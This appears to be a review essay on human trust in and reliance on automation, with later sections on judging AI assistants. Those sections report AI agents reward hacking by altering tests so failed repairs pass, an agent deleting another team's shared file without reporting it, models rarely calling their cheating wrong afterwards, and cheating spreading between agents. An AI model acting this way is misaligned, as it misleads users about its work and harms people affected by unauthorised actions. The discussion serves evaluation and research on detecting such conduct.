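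A statistical model that combined operators' ratings of trust and self-confidence with each person's bias accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variance in the use of the three controllers. The next experiment gave similar results with different faults, and people's biases matched their general attitudes to automation.

Trust and self-confidence account for only part of these percentages. The biases explain some of the variance. Earlier values explain some too, because the model is autoregressive (it predicts each value partly from earlier ones) and people who leave a controller on automatic in one trial often leave it there in the next.

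In the cognitive model, reliance depends on two judgements of competence, one about the machine and one about oneself. Suppose two operators both rate their trust in a controller at 7 out of 10, but one rates her own skill at 5 and the other at 9. The first will probably use the controller and the second probably won't. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) similarly predicts that use depends on the difference in reliability between the aid and manual operation.

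People are poor judges of their own reliability. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) describes a 1995 study by Riley in which people's self-confidence influenced whether they used automation but did not accurately reflect how well they did the task. In a 2003 study by de Vries and colleagues, people who planned routes badly by hand were no more likely to use a planning aid than those who planned well.

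In Patton's first experiment, students dispatched trucks as they filled up while also matching package barcodes, which were easy to tell apart in one condition and hard in the other. An automatic alert told them when a truck was full, and was right on 13 of 15 trials. After practising with and without the alert, students chose whether to have it for the next block of trials, once in each condition. Among the 150 students analysed, those who never chose the alert trusted it less than the others did. They also had the highest self-confidence, while those who chose it both times had the lowest.

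Patton collected these ratings after each choice to avoid influencing it. The choice could therefore have affected the ratings, since a student who had just dispatched a block of trucks unaided might have gained confidence from the practice. The students also didn't simply choose whichever they rated higher. More than half of their choices were for the alert, although their self-confidence averaged about 6.4 out of 10 and their trust about 5.4. This makes sense because the alert only gave advice, so a student could use it and still watch the truck.

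### Weighing trust against risk

In the model by Wisniewski and colleagues, people form an intention about relying on a system by weighing trust as an attitude against "perceived risk", meaning the outcomes they expect without the system. Perceived risk includes self-confidence, workload and anything else that doesn't involve the system. The name is a little confusing, because a person may expect to do very well without it.

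Relying on the system and not relying on it each have a range of possible outcomes. In one of their examples, a driver with an outdated navigation system can stay on her usual motorway and probably arrive slightly early, or take the local roads it suggests and arrive early or late, depending on how many other drivers go the same way. Two drivers who agree on all of this may still choose differently if one wants the best chance of being early and the other mainly wants to avoid being late.

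The cost of a mistake can also differ between the two options. Suppose an operator thinks that the controller gets 90 per cent of batches right and that she would get 85 per cent right by hand. An unnoticed mistake by the controller costs 3 units, because it continues until someone looks at the output. A mistake of her own costs only 1.5, because she is at the controls and catches it sooner. Her expected losses per batch are:

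- Using the controller: 0.10 × 3 = 0.30
- Working by hand: 0.15 × 1.5 = 0.225

She works by hand, although she thinks the controller is more competent than she is. She would use the controller if she thought it got more than 92.5 per cent of batches right. She would also use it if an alarm reduced the loss from each mistake to below 2.25, even if she thought it made mistakes just as often.

### Workload and the effort of switching

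So far the example assumes that mistakes are the only cost of working by hand. If manual work also takes attention that she needs for the heater, at a cost of 0.10 per batch, its total rises to 0.325 and she should use the controller. If setting up the controller also adds 0.05 per batch, its total rises to 0.35 and she should go back to working by hand, even though her opinion of the controller has stayed the same throughout.

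In *Modeling strategic behavior in human-automation interaction* (1993), Alex Kirlik argued that an aid "can (and should) go unused" when operating it takes too much work. An autopilot or similar aid removes some work but adds other work, because someone has to program, engage and disengage it. Even an aid that works perfectly once it is running may not be worth starting for a short job. People also tend to pick one level of automation and stay with it when they could choose between several, according to research cited by Patton. In another study, participants with seven hours of training changed levels more often than newcomers did, in part because switching took them less mental effort.

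The evidence on workload is mixed. When automation is always present, people generally depend on it more as the task gets harder. Early studies found that difficulty made no difference when people had to decide whether to turn it on, though one had only ten participants. Patton found no significant difference in the warehouse experiment either, with 60 per cent choosing the alert in one condition and 55 per cent in the other. But the harder barcodes raised students' ratings of their workload only from 3.33 to 3.55 on a five-point scale, so the students may not have felt much need for help.

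In a second experiment, participants had to detect hostile ships at four levels of difficulty, and their use of automation differed between the easiest and the hardest. A third experiment found that perceived workload influenced use. People may therefore respond to how hard a task feels, and to its actual difficulty only when the difference is large enough to notice.

An operator also decides whether to rely on automation many times in a shift. *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) models reliance as a series of decisions in which her preference for automatic or manual control changes over time. Decision field theory treats a decision as a preference that builds up until it is strong enough to act on. If that is right, a small loss of trust may have no visible effect at first, but one more bad batch may then be enough to make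 her switch to manual control.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See use three terms for how well trust matches what a system can do. The tables below express trust as the percentage of shifts on which the operator expects the controller to succeed. This simplifies trust, which also includes a feeling, but it puts trust and competence on the same scale.

Trust is poorly *calibrated* when it exceeds what the system can do, which Lee and See call "overtrust", or falls short of it, which they call "distrust".

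| Actual success rate | Well-calibrated trust | Overtrust | Distrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 80% | 40% |
| 75% | 75% | 95% | 55% |

*Resolution* is poor when a large difference in capability makes only a small difference to trust.

| Actual success rate | Good resolution, good calibration | Good resolution, poor calibration | Poor resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 30% | 68% |
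| 70% | 70% | 50% | 70% |
| 90% | 90% | 70% | 72% |

The operator in the third column is too pessimistic about every controller, but she would easily pick the best of the three. The operator in the last column is right on average but would have little preference among them. Resolution also seems to depend on the size of the difference. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* (Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll, 2024) reports that users are more sensitive to moderate or large differences in reliability.

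*Specificity* is how closely trust follows a particular function of the system (functional specificity) or its condition at a particular time (temporal specificity). Suppose a dirty flow sensor cuts the success rate of the day operator's controller on ordinary shifts to 20 per cent.

| Situation | Actual success rate | High functional and temporal specificity | High functional specificity only | Neither |
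|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shift, clean sensor | 99% | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| Start-up, clean sensor | 60% | 60% | 60% | 95% |
| Ordinary shift, dirty sensor | 20% | 20% | 99% | 95% |

An operator whose trust has only functional specificity is careful during start-ups but doesn't react when the sensor gets dirty. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* made a similar mistake after their receiver lost its signal, if their trust was as high as it seems. In Muir and Moray's *Trust in automation. Part II*, distrust spread between two functions of a pump but not to independent components, so people's trust was specific to the component but not to the function.

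Calibration is hard to measure with a questionnaire, because a rating of 6 out of 7 does not correspond to any particular success rate. Resolution is easier to measure, since researchers can change the system's reliability and see how much the ratings change. Lucas and colleagues also extend calibration beyond performance to the other bases of trust. For example, a worker could be right that the designers of a warehouse robot meant it to be safe and still overrate its ability to avoid her.

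### Good decisions from bad estimates, and the reverse

Suppose an operator expects the controller to succeed on 80 per cent of shifts when it actually succeeds on 95 per cent, and she would succeed on 70 per cent by hand. If mistakes are equally harmful either way, she should use the controller, and she does. Her reliance is appropriate even though her trust is badly calibrated, because any estimate above 70 per cent would have led her to the same choice.

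An operator who trusts a controller accurately can still make the wrong choice if she underrates her own skill. For example, she will use a controller that she correctly expects to succeed 80 per cent of the time if she thinks she would succeed only 75 per cent of the time by hand, even if her actual rate would be 90 per cent. Wisniewski and colleagues add that risk aversion can also lead to the wrong choice, even when someone has judged everything correctly.

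Accurate trust can still lead to poor decisions when people choose case by case whether to follow advice. Suppose an aid classifies each alarm as real or false and is right 90 per cent of the time. An operator with no other information should always follow it, which would make her right 90 per cent of the time too. But people sometimes follow advice about as often as it is right, which Patton calls "probability matching". If she follows the aid on a random 90 per cent of alarms and does the opposite on the rest, she will be right on only 82 per cent (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Patton notes that people working with automation often do no better than the automation alone, and sometimes do worse.

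An operator who does have other information could do better than the aid. Raees and Papangelis therefore favour a stricter standard, under which people rely appropriately only if they can tell correct advice from incorrect and act accordingly. They reviewed 22 experiments on decisions made with AI. Ten measured reliance by whether people followed correct advice and rejected incorrect advice in their final decisions. Another ten also considered what people had decided before seeing the advice, because someone who accepts correct advice may already have reached the same answer.

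Suppose a person would be right on 85 cases out of 100 without help and an aid is right on 90. They disagree on 19 cases, where the person is right on 7 and the aid on 12. They agree on the other 81, and both are wrong on 3 of those.

| What the person does when they disagree | Correct advice accepted | Incorrect advice rejected | Final decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the aid | 12 of 12 | 0 of 7 | 90 |
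| Never follows the aid | 0 of 12 | 7 of 7 | 85 |
| Always picks the right side | 12 of 12 | 7 of 7 | 97 |

Knowing that the aid is right 90 per cent of the time is enough for her to choose the first row over the second. It doesn't help her reach the third, because an overall success rate doesn't show in which of the 19 disagreements she should overrule the aid. For that she needs much more specific trust, or enough skill to check the advice herself.

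### How far trust and reliance diverge in experiments

*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reports an average correlation of 0.15 between trust and reliance across earlier experiments, which means that on average trust accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in reliance. Individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, though the highest came from just six people. Patton and Wickens conclude that people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. They also found that when experimenters made automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as reliance.

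Patton's average correlation of 0.15 compares different people, while Lee's model, which produced figures of 60 per cent and more, followed changes over time. This difference could explain the gap between the results, which looks too large to be due only to the other terms in Lee's model. Suppose one operator's trust varies between 4 and 6 out of 10, and she uses the controller on 40 per cent of trials when her trust is lowest and 60 per cent when it is highest. A colleague's trust varies between 7 and 9, and his use rises with it from 20 to 40 per cent. Both use the controller more when they trust it more, yet the more trusting of the two uses it less. This may have happened in Lee and Moray's earlier experiment, from 1992, where trust and use had slightly negative correlations, between −0.17 and −0.23, across the 18 participants.

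*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) found no link between trust and reliance among 17 US Army aviators with an average of about 2,200 flight hours. In each of four five-minute trials, the aviators tracked a target, managed resources, monitored systems and handled communications at the same time. They could automate any of these tasks whenever they liked, and a prompt suggested doing so when their performance dropped. The automation was 70 per cent reliable in half of the trials and 90 per cent reliable in the other half.

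Neither the aviators' propensity to trust nor the trust they reported after each trial predicted how long they left the automation on. The automation's reliability made no significant difference either, but the type of task did. Of the 68 trials, aviators turned on the automation unprompted in 59 for resource management, 51 for tracking, 25 for communications, and 24 for system monitoring. They were also more likely to follow a prompt when their workload was high. Ranes and colleagues call the result a "belief-behavior gap".

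The gap may be smaller than it looks. With 17 people, a simple correlation has to exceed about 0.48 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one, although testing each aviator four times helps a little. The aviators also gave one opinion of the automation as a whole on the questionnaire but made separate decisions about four tasks. Ranes and colleagues did not ask how confident the aviators were at doing each task by hand, and Lee's results suggest that this confidence is half of the explanation.

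Older studies found similar gaps. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* describes a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system improved the calibration of people's confidence in it but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. A trusting attitude evidently doesn't have to make people careless. In a 1993 study by Singh and colleagues, which Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4 per cent of its failures when its reliability was constant, compared with 18.7 per cent for the others.

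In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues gave people doing an X-ray screening task advice from both an automated aid and what they believed was another person at the same time. Among those who took any advice, people who liked the aid better than the person relied on it more during the first half of the task. In the second half, neither liking nor trust predicted whose advice they followed.

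### Whether trust is still worth measuring

Raees and Papangelis favor measuring reliance directly. Someone might rate a system highly because it agrees with them, and the ratings would not show whether they can spot its mistakes. This is a strong argument if the purpose is to find out whether people use a system well, because the good or harm comes from their decisions. But their review is weaker evidence of a gap between trust and reliance, since at most nine of its 22 experiments asked people about trust.

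Patton, who found the low correlation, still thinks trust matters because it affects the operator. Two operators may both leave the controller on all day, but the one who distrusts it will be under more stress and will keep checking it, which takes her attention away from the heater. Some evidence supports this. In three studies that measured how much people looked at the automation, the average correlation with trust was −0.31, about twice as strong as the correlation between trust and reliance. Lee's fourth experiment also found that operators monitored controllers more often when they distrusted them. Among the aviators, using the automation was associated with better scores but not with lower workload, and Ranes and colleagues suspect that the aviators kept monitoring it.

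Trust ratings also help explain why people behave as they do. Parasuraman and Riley warned in 1997 that the influences on automation use interact, and that large differences between people make such use hard to predict. A manager may see from the log that an operator never uses a good controller, but not why. He could show her the controller's record if she underrates it, or her own record if she overrates herself. If the problem is that the controller takes ten minutes to set up, neither record will help, and he needs an engineer. He can only tell these cases apart by asking about trust, self-confidence and effort separately.

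A log is also a poor guide to what people will do when conditions change. In the log, the busy operator who leaves the controller on despite her doubts looks the same as a colleague who is happy with it. Once someone repairs the heater and she has time to run the pumps herself, she may turn the controller off. The manager could have foreseen this by asking her how much she trusted it.

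## Judging the competence of general-purpose AI systems

The manager of the pump plant can judge his controller by its log because the controller has one job and anyone can read the flow meter. Suppose he also starts using an AI assistant to draft shift reports, answer questions about the pump manuals and repair the program that records the flow. *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) points out that researchers developed theories of trust in automation mainly for systems with bounded tasks and outputs that are fairly easy to measure. A chatbot's work is open-ended, and if it has a memory, its behaviour also changes as it adapts to its user.

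The cognitive model can still apply to the assistant. The manager can judge how well it does each task and base his trust on that judgement. But judging accurately will be much harder, and even if he knows what the assistant can do, he may not know whether it will do what he asks.

### Uneven competence

Suppose the manager asks the assistant for a pump's maximum flow, which the manual states in a sentence on page 3. Then he asks for the maximum flow with a thick liquid, which is in a table with a footnote that excludes some pumps. He sees these as the same sort of question, but the assistant may almost always answer the first kind correctly and often get the second wrong.

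Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, has published results for harder work. Its GDP.pdf test asks models questions about 100 professional documents from ten fields. To answer, they must combine evidence from text, tables, charts, footnotes and exclusions. In early September 2026 the best model was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which fully succeeded on 33.2 per cent of the tasks. The same model also came first on a test of business workflows, with a score of 69 per cent, in another report that month (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

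Part of the gap comes from the scoring. GDP.pdf gives an answer credit only if it meets every criterion that experts wrote, about 13 per document. If a task has 12 criteria and a model has a 91 per cent chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, it will meet all 12 only 32 per cent of the time. So a model with a low score may still get most of the details right. But a manager who sets his pumps by the answer may need every detail to be right, as the scoring requires.

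A pump operator can extend her judgement of a controller to other tasks that use the same parts, but a manager using an AI assistant can't see which of his questions rely on the same abilities.

His experience with one task is therefore weak evidence about another. Suppose the assistant's success rates on all his tasks average 60 per cent, and it gets 95 per cent of shift reports right, which is 35 points above the average. If tasks have only a little in common, he might expect 30 per cent of that difference to carry over to questions about manuals. He would then estimate a success rate of about 70 per cent for those questions (60 + 0.3 × 35). Another hundred good shift reports would make him surer of the assistant's success rate on reports but would hardly change his estimate for manuals.

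People in Biswas and colleagues' experiment carried over about thirty per cent. The right amount for a real assistant may be higher or lower, depending on how closely its abilities are related.

Experience with one task is probably more useful for choosing between models than for judging how well a model will do a different task. GPT-6 Astra led both tests, although its success rates on them were very different. If the manager finds that one assistant writes better reports than another, he has some reason to expect it to read manuals better too, but much less reason to expect it to read them well.

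### Fluency and a human-like manner

Fluency is a fair sign of knowledge in people, since it is hard to talk at length about a subject without knowing something about it. But a language model can write smoothly about almost anything, whether or not what it writes is correct. Its fluency doesn't vary enough with its competence, so fluency is a poor cue in the sense of Schlicker and colleagues' model.

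The quality of a system's writing can even mislead people about its competence. Artificial Analysis also runs AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects that scores presentation separately from analysis. GPT-6 Astra scored higher on analysis than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but lower on presentation, where the older model still led all others. Someone who chose between the two by how polished their work looked would have picked the one that was worse at analysis.

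A human-like manner could mislead people in a similar way. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) studied 1,256 people, more than 90 per cent of them from the United States. Participants asked a simulated financial adviser how to invest their savings. The adviser had either a human photo or a picture of a computer, either the name "David" or a bot's code number, and either a friendly or a machine-like style. Each participant used one of the eight possible versions, chosen at random. They then rated how human-like the adviser seemed, their cognitive trust in it (based on its credibility and competence) and their affective trust (based on its warmth and goodwill).

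People who found the adviser more human-like trusted it more, with a correlation of 0.39 for cognitive trust and 0.59 for affective trust. The link with cognitive trust was stronger among people who said they knew little about finance. For them, each extra point of human-likeness on a seven-point scale was associated with about 0.25 points more cognitive trust, compared with about 0.18 for people who said they knew a lot.

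Reani and colleagues conclude that anthropomorphism increases trust, but their experiment does not support so strong a conclusion. The version of the adviser that people used made no significant difference to either kind of trust. The correlations could instead reflect a halo effect, in which people who liked the adviser called it both human-like and competent.

The experiment doesn't rule out an effect either, because the most human-like version scored only 0.57 points higher on human-likeness than the most machine-like one. A friendly style did the most to make the system seem human-like, while the name "David" made practically no difference. Going by the correlational results, a 0.57-point increase in human-likeness would raise cognitive trust by about 0.12 points, a difference the study would probably have missed with around 157 people per version.

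### When a system seems to get better or worse

People can also misjudge a system whose outputs they check one by one. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) reports three experiments with systems that were right 80 per cent of the time in each of three rounds. In one, 107 people checked whether a system had found the human faces in 90 pictures. In the other two, 144 online workers and 94 students checked whether a system had correctly classified 45 textbook passages as history or computer science. The classifier showed them the five words that contributed most to each decision.

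After each round, participants estimated the system's accuracy. In the picture task, their estimates dropped from the first round to the last. In both text experiments the estimates rose, although the system was no more accurate at the end than at the start.

Honeycutt and colleagues mainly studied whether giving feedback changes what people think of a system. In the picture task, some participants only marked each output right or wrong, while others also redrew the boxes around the faces. The results of this experiment are weaker than the abstract's claim that giving feedback on objective errors lowered both trust and perceived accuracy. The effect on estimated accuracy narrowly missed significance, and trust did not differ significantly between the groups. People who redrew the boxes did think the system had changed more for the worse. In the text experiments, the kind of feedback made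 no significant difference to participants' trust or estimates of accuracy.

They explain the opposite trends by saying that a face is either there or not, whereas which words are most relevant is partly a matter of opinion, so people may have gradually come to accept the system's choices. This is plausible, but the tasks also differed in other ways, such as how long each item took to check. The study also provides little evidence on whether trust follows perceived competence, because two of its three statements about trust were really about how well the system performed.

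Neither system was a chatbot, but an assistant does both kinds of work. If the same trends hold, the manager could come to underrate the assistant at jobs where its mistakes are obvious and overrate it at jobs where he gets used to its reasoning.

### Guessing

An assistant that doesn't know the answer to a question can say so or make one up. Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Its "hallucination rate" takes the questions a model did not answer correctly and measures how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting, down from 92 per cent for its predecessor, with only a modest increase in accuracy.

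Such a change matters a lot to users even if the model gains no knowledge. Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, and a third can answer only 50 but seldom guesses.

| Correct answers | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers | Declined | Share of answers given that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 92% | 37 | 3 | 62% |
| 60 | 51% | 20 | 20 | 75% |
| 50 | 20% | 10 | 40 | 83% |

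The third model has the least knowledge, but users have the most reason to believe its answers. The best choice of model depends on how much harm a mistake could do. The manager might want as many ideas as possible for cutting the electricity bill, and could discard the bad ones. He would probably want the third model for a pressure limit, because a wrong figure could damage a pump.

"Guessing" is a slightly loose term here, because the hallucination rate also includes errors that a model learned from false statements in its training data. Still, GPT-6 Astra came first on the document and workflow tests while giving wrong answers to about half of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. A very capable model can therefore be unreliable at indicating when it doesn't know an answer.

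### Cheating

AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer, can also cheat. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines it as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. For example, if the manager tells an agent to repair his flow-recording program, the agent could alter the test so that the broken program passes. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses "cheating" without necessarily implying intent to deceive.

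In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record that includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the test consists of 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one scenario, the task was to free up space in storage that several teams shared. An agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

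The table shows the average share of runs in which each model cheated, for some of the 20 models. The figures for the Claude and Grok models come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
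| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

With 25 scenarios and five repeats, a rate of 0.8 per cent could come from a single run, so the order of the top two means very little. The difference between 0.8 and 62.8 per cent is far too large to be due to chance.

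A lack of ability doesn't seem to explain the high rates of cheating. In September, Grok 4.6 came second on Artificial Analysis's workflow test, at 67 per cent, only two points behind GPT-6 Astra. The next version, Grok 4.7, cheated in half of Gray Swan's runs. These results are for different versions, but it would be surprising if the newer one were much less capable.

The figures also depend on the test. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates on Gray Swan's test, but models from both companies cheated in AISI's cybersecurity tests. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five models that AISI tested took banned shortcuts. When the testers asked about the cheating afterwards, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models tasks that offered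 shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, and at least one model never took them.

Whether an AI agent cheats also depends on the agents it works with. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94 per cent cheated if the teammate's cheat had succeeded. The effect carried over to a new problem, where 70 per cent of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record. An agent's cheating rate, like its competence, therefore depends on the conditions, and a figure from tests of single agents may be much too low for a team of them.

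### Cheats that look like successes

Cheating differs from the pump controller's failures because it can make failed work pass the check that the user relies on. Suppose the manager gives an agent 100 programs to repair and counts a repair as successful if the tests pass. The agent repairs 70, alters the tests for 20 and visibly fails on 10. He concludes that it succeeds 90 per cent of the time. A second agent repairs 75 and reports that it couldn't repair the other 25. The second agent is better, but he would rate it much lower, at 75 per cent.

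AISI similarly warns that cheating can make tests overstate what a model can do, and can mislead users about tasks where success is hard to verify. Cheating is also hard for researchers to detect, because, as Efroni notes, they usually rely on people or other AI models to inspect an agent's work, and both can be unreliable. Efroni's solution is to plant known loopholes in the tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. The manager could do the same with a few of his programs, but he would only catch the agent using loopholes he had thought of.

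User reports may also be a poor guide to how often agents cheat. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* presents 3,607 complaints about AI agents from public posts. An AI model labelled 43.4 per cent of them as overeagerness and 6.0 per cent as reward hacking. Nobody verified the complaints, and users may complain more about overeagerness because unwanted changes are easier to notice than cheating that makes a job look finished.

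### Whether competence is enough

Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) write in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* that early models based trust in automation on its technical performance, and that the progress of AI led researchers to also consider its apparent intentions and the ethics of its actions. They have good reason to, because AI systems can guess or cheat. The manager needs to know whether the assistant can repair his program, whether it will actually do so, and whether it will report truthfully what it did.

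On this view, purpose and honesty must again count as bases of trust in their own right, much as benevolence and integrity do in Mayer and colleagues' model of trust between people. Baltes and colleagues report that philosophical accounts of trust, though they differ, also require people to rely on both the trustee's willingness and its competence.

A defender of the simpler model can reply that the manager only has to describe the task properly. If the task is to produce a working program and a true report without altering the tests, a faked repair is just a failure. A wrong guess is also a failure if the task is to answer correctly or say that the answer is unknown. Purpose and honesty then become parts of competence at doing what was asked, and nobody has to decide whether a language model has intentions.

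This reply works well for predicting success under fixed conditions, but less well when conditions change. The agent that repaired 70 programs and faked 20 might have properly repaired 15 of those 20 if it could not have altered the tests. It is 70 per cent competent at doing what was asked, but in that case the manager could raise this to 85 per cent by locking the tests. If the agent were unable to repair more than 70, locking the tests would not help, and he would need a better model. The manager cannot tell which is the case from a single success rate.

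People also can't list everything they want. Whoever asked the agent to free up space presumably didn't tell it to keep files that other teams were using. If we count that as part of the request anyway, then "what was asked" includes anything the user might later object to.

Honesty is the strongest candidate for a separate basis for trust, because it affects the evidence about everything else. The manager judges the assistant's work partly from its own reports, for example that it ran the tests and they passed. If it makes an arithmetic mistake, he should mainly lower his opinion of its arithmetic, but if he discovers that it reported tests it never ran, he has reason to doubt its whole record.

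For these reasons, it seems better to keep the bases separate. The manager can still use one overall success rate to decide whether to hand over a familiar job, but he needs the separate judgements to decide what to check, and what to change after a failure.

### What to tell users

Someone who counts purpose and honesty as part of competence would give users one success rate for each kind of task, with faked work and wrong guesses counted as failures. The label on the manager's agent might read "repairs 70 programs in 100 as asked". This is easy to understand, and it would stop developers from advertising the 90 in 100 that seemed to work. But an assistant would need many such figures, and they would apply only in conditions like those of the tests.

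Someone who keeps the bases separate would tell users what the system can do, how often it gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer, and when it tends to cheat. The manager could act on each of these, for instance by asking for a page reference or locking the tests. Baltes and colleagues cite an argument by Manzini and colleagues that users also need evidence about an assistant's design, its developer's practices and oversight by outside bodies. But this gives users more to read, and they may not know how to weigh it.

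Reani and colleagues make suggestions that would suit either approach. An adviser could accompany each recommendation with a short note on its data, how it was validated and how uncertain it is. It could use friendly language only alongside such evidence, and state the consequences for the user if the advice were wrong. Their experiment tested none of these ideas. If the assistant writes the note itself, the note may just be more fluent text, and Baltes and colleagues mention that people sometimes trust a system because of the mere illusion of an explanation. A figure from an independent test would be harder to fake.

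Users also need to know when the system changes. Fabes and colleagues point out that providers can update a chatbot without telling anyone. The fall in the hallucination rate from 92 to 51 per cent shows how much can change from one model to the next. If a provider makes such a change without telling the manager, he will keep judging the new model by his experience of the old one.
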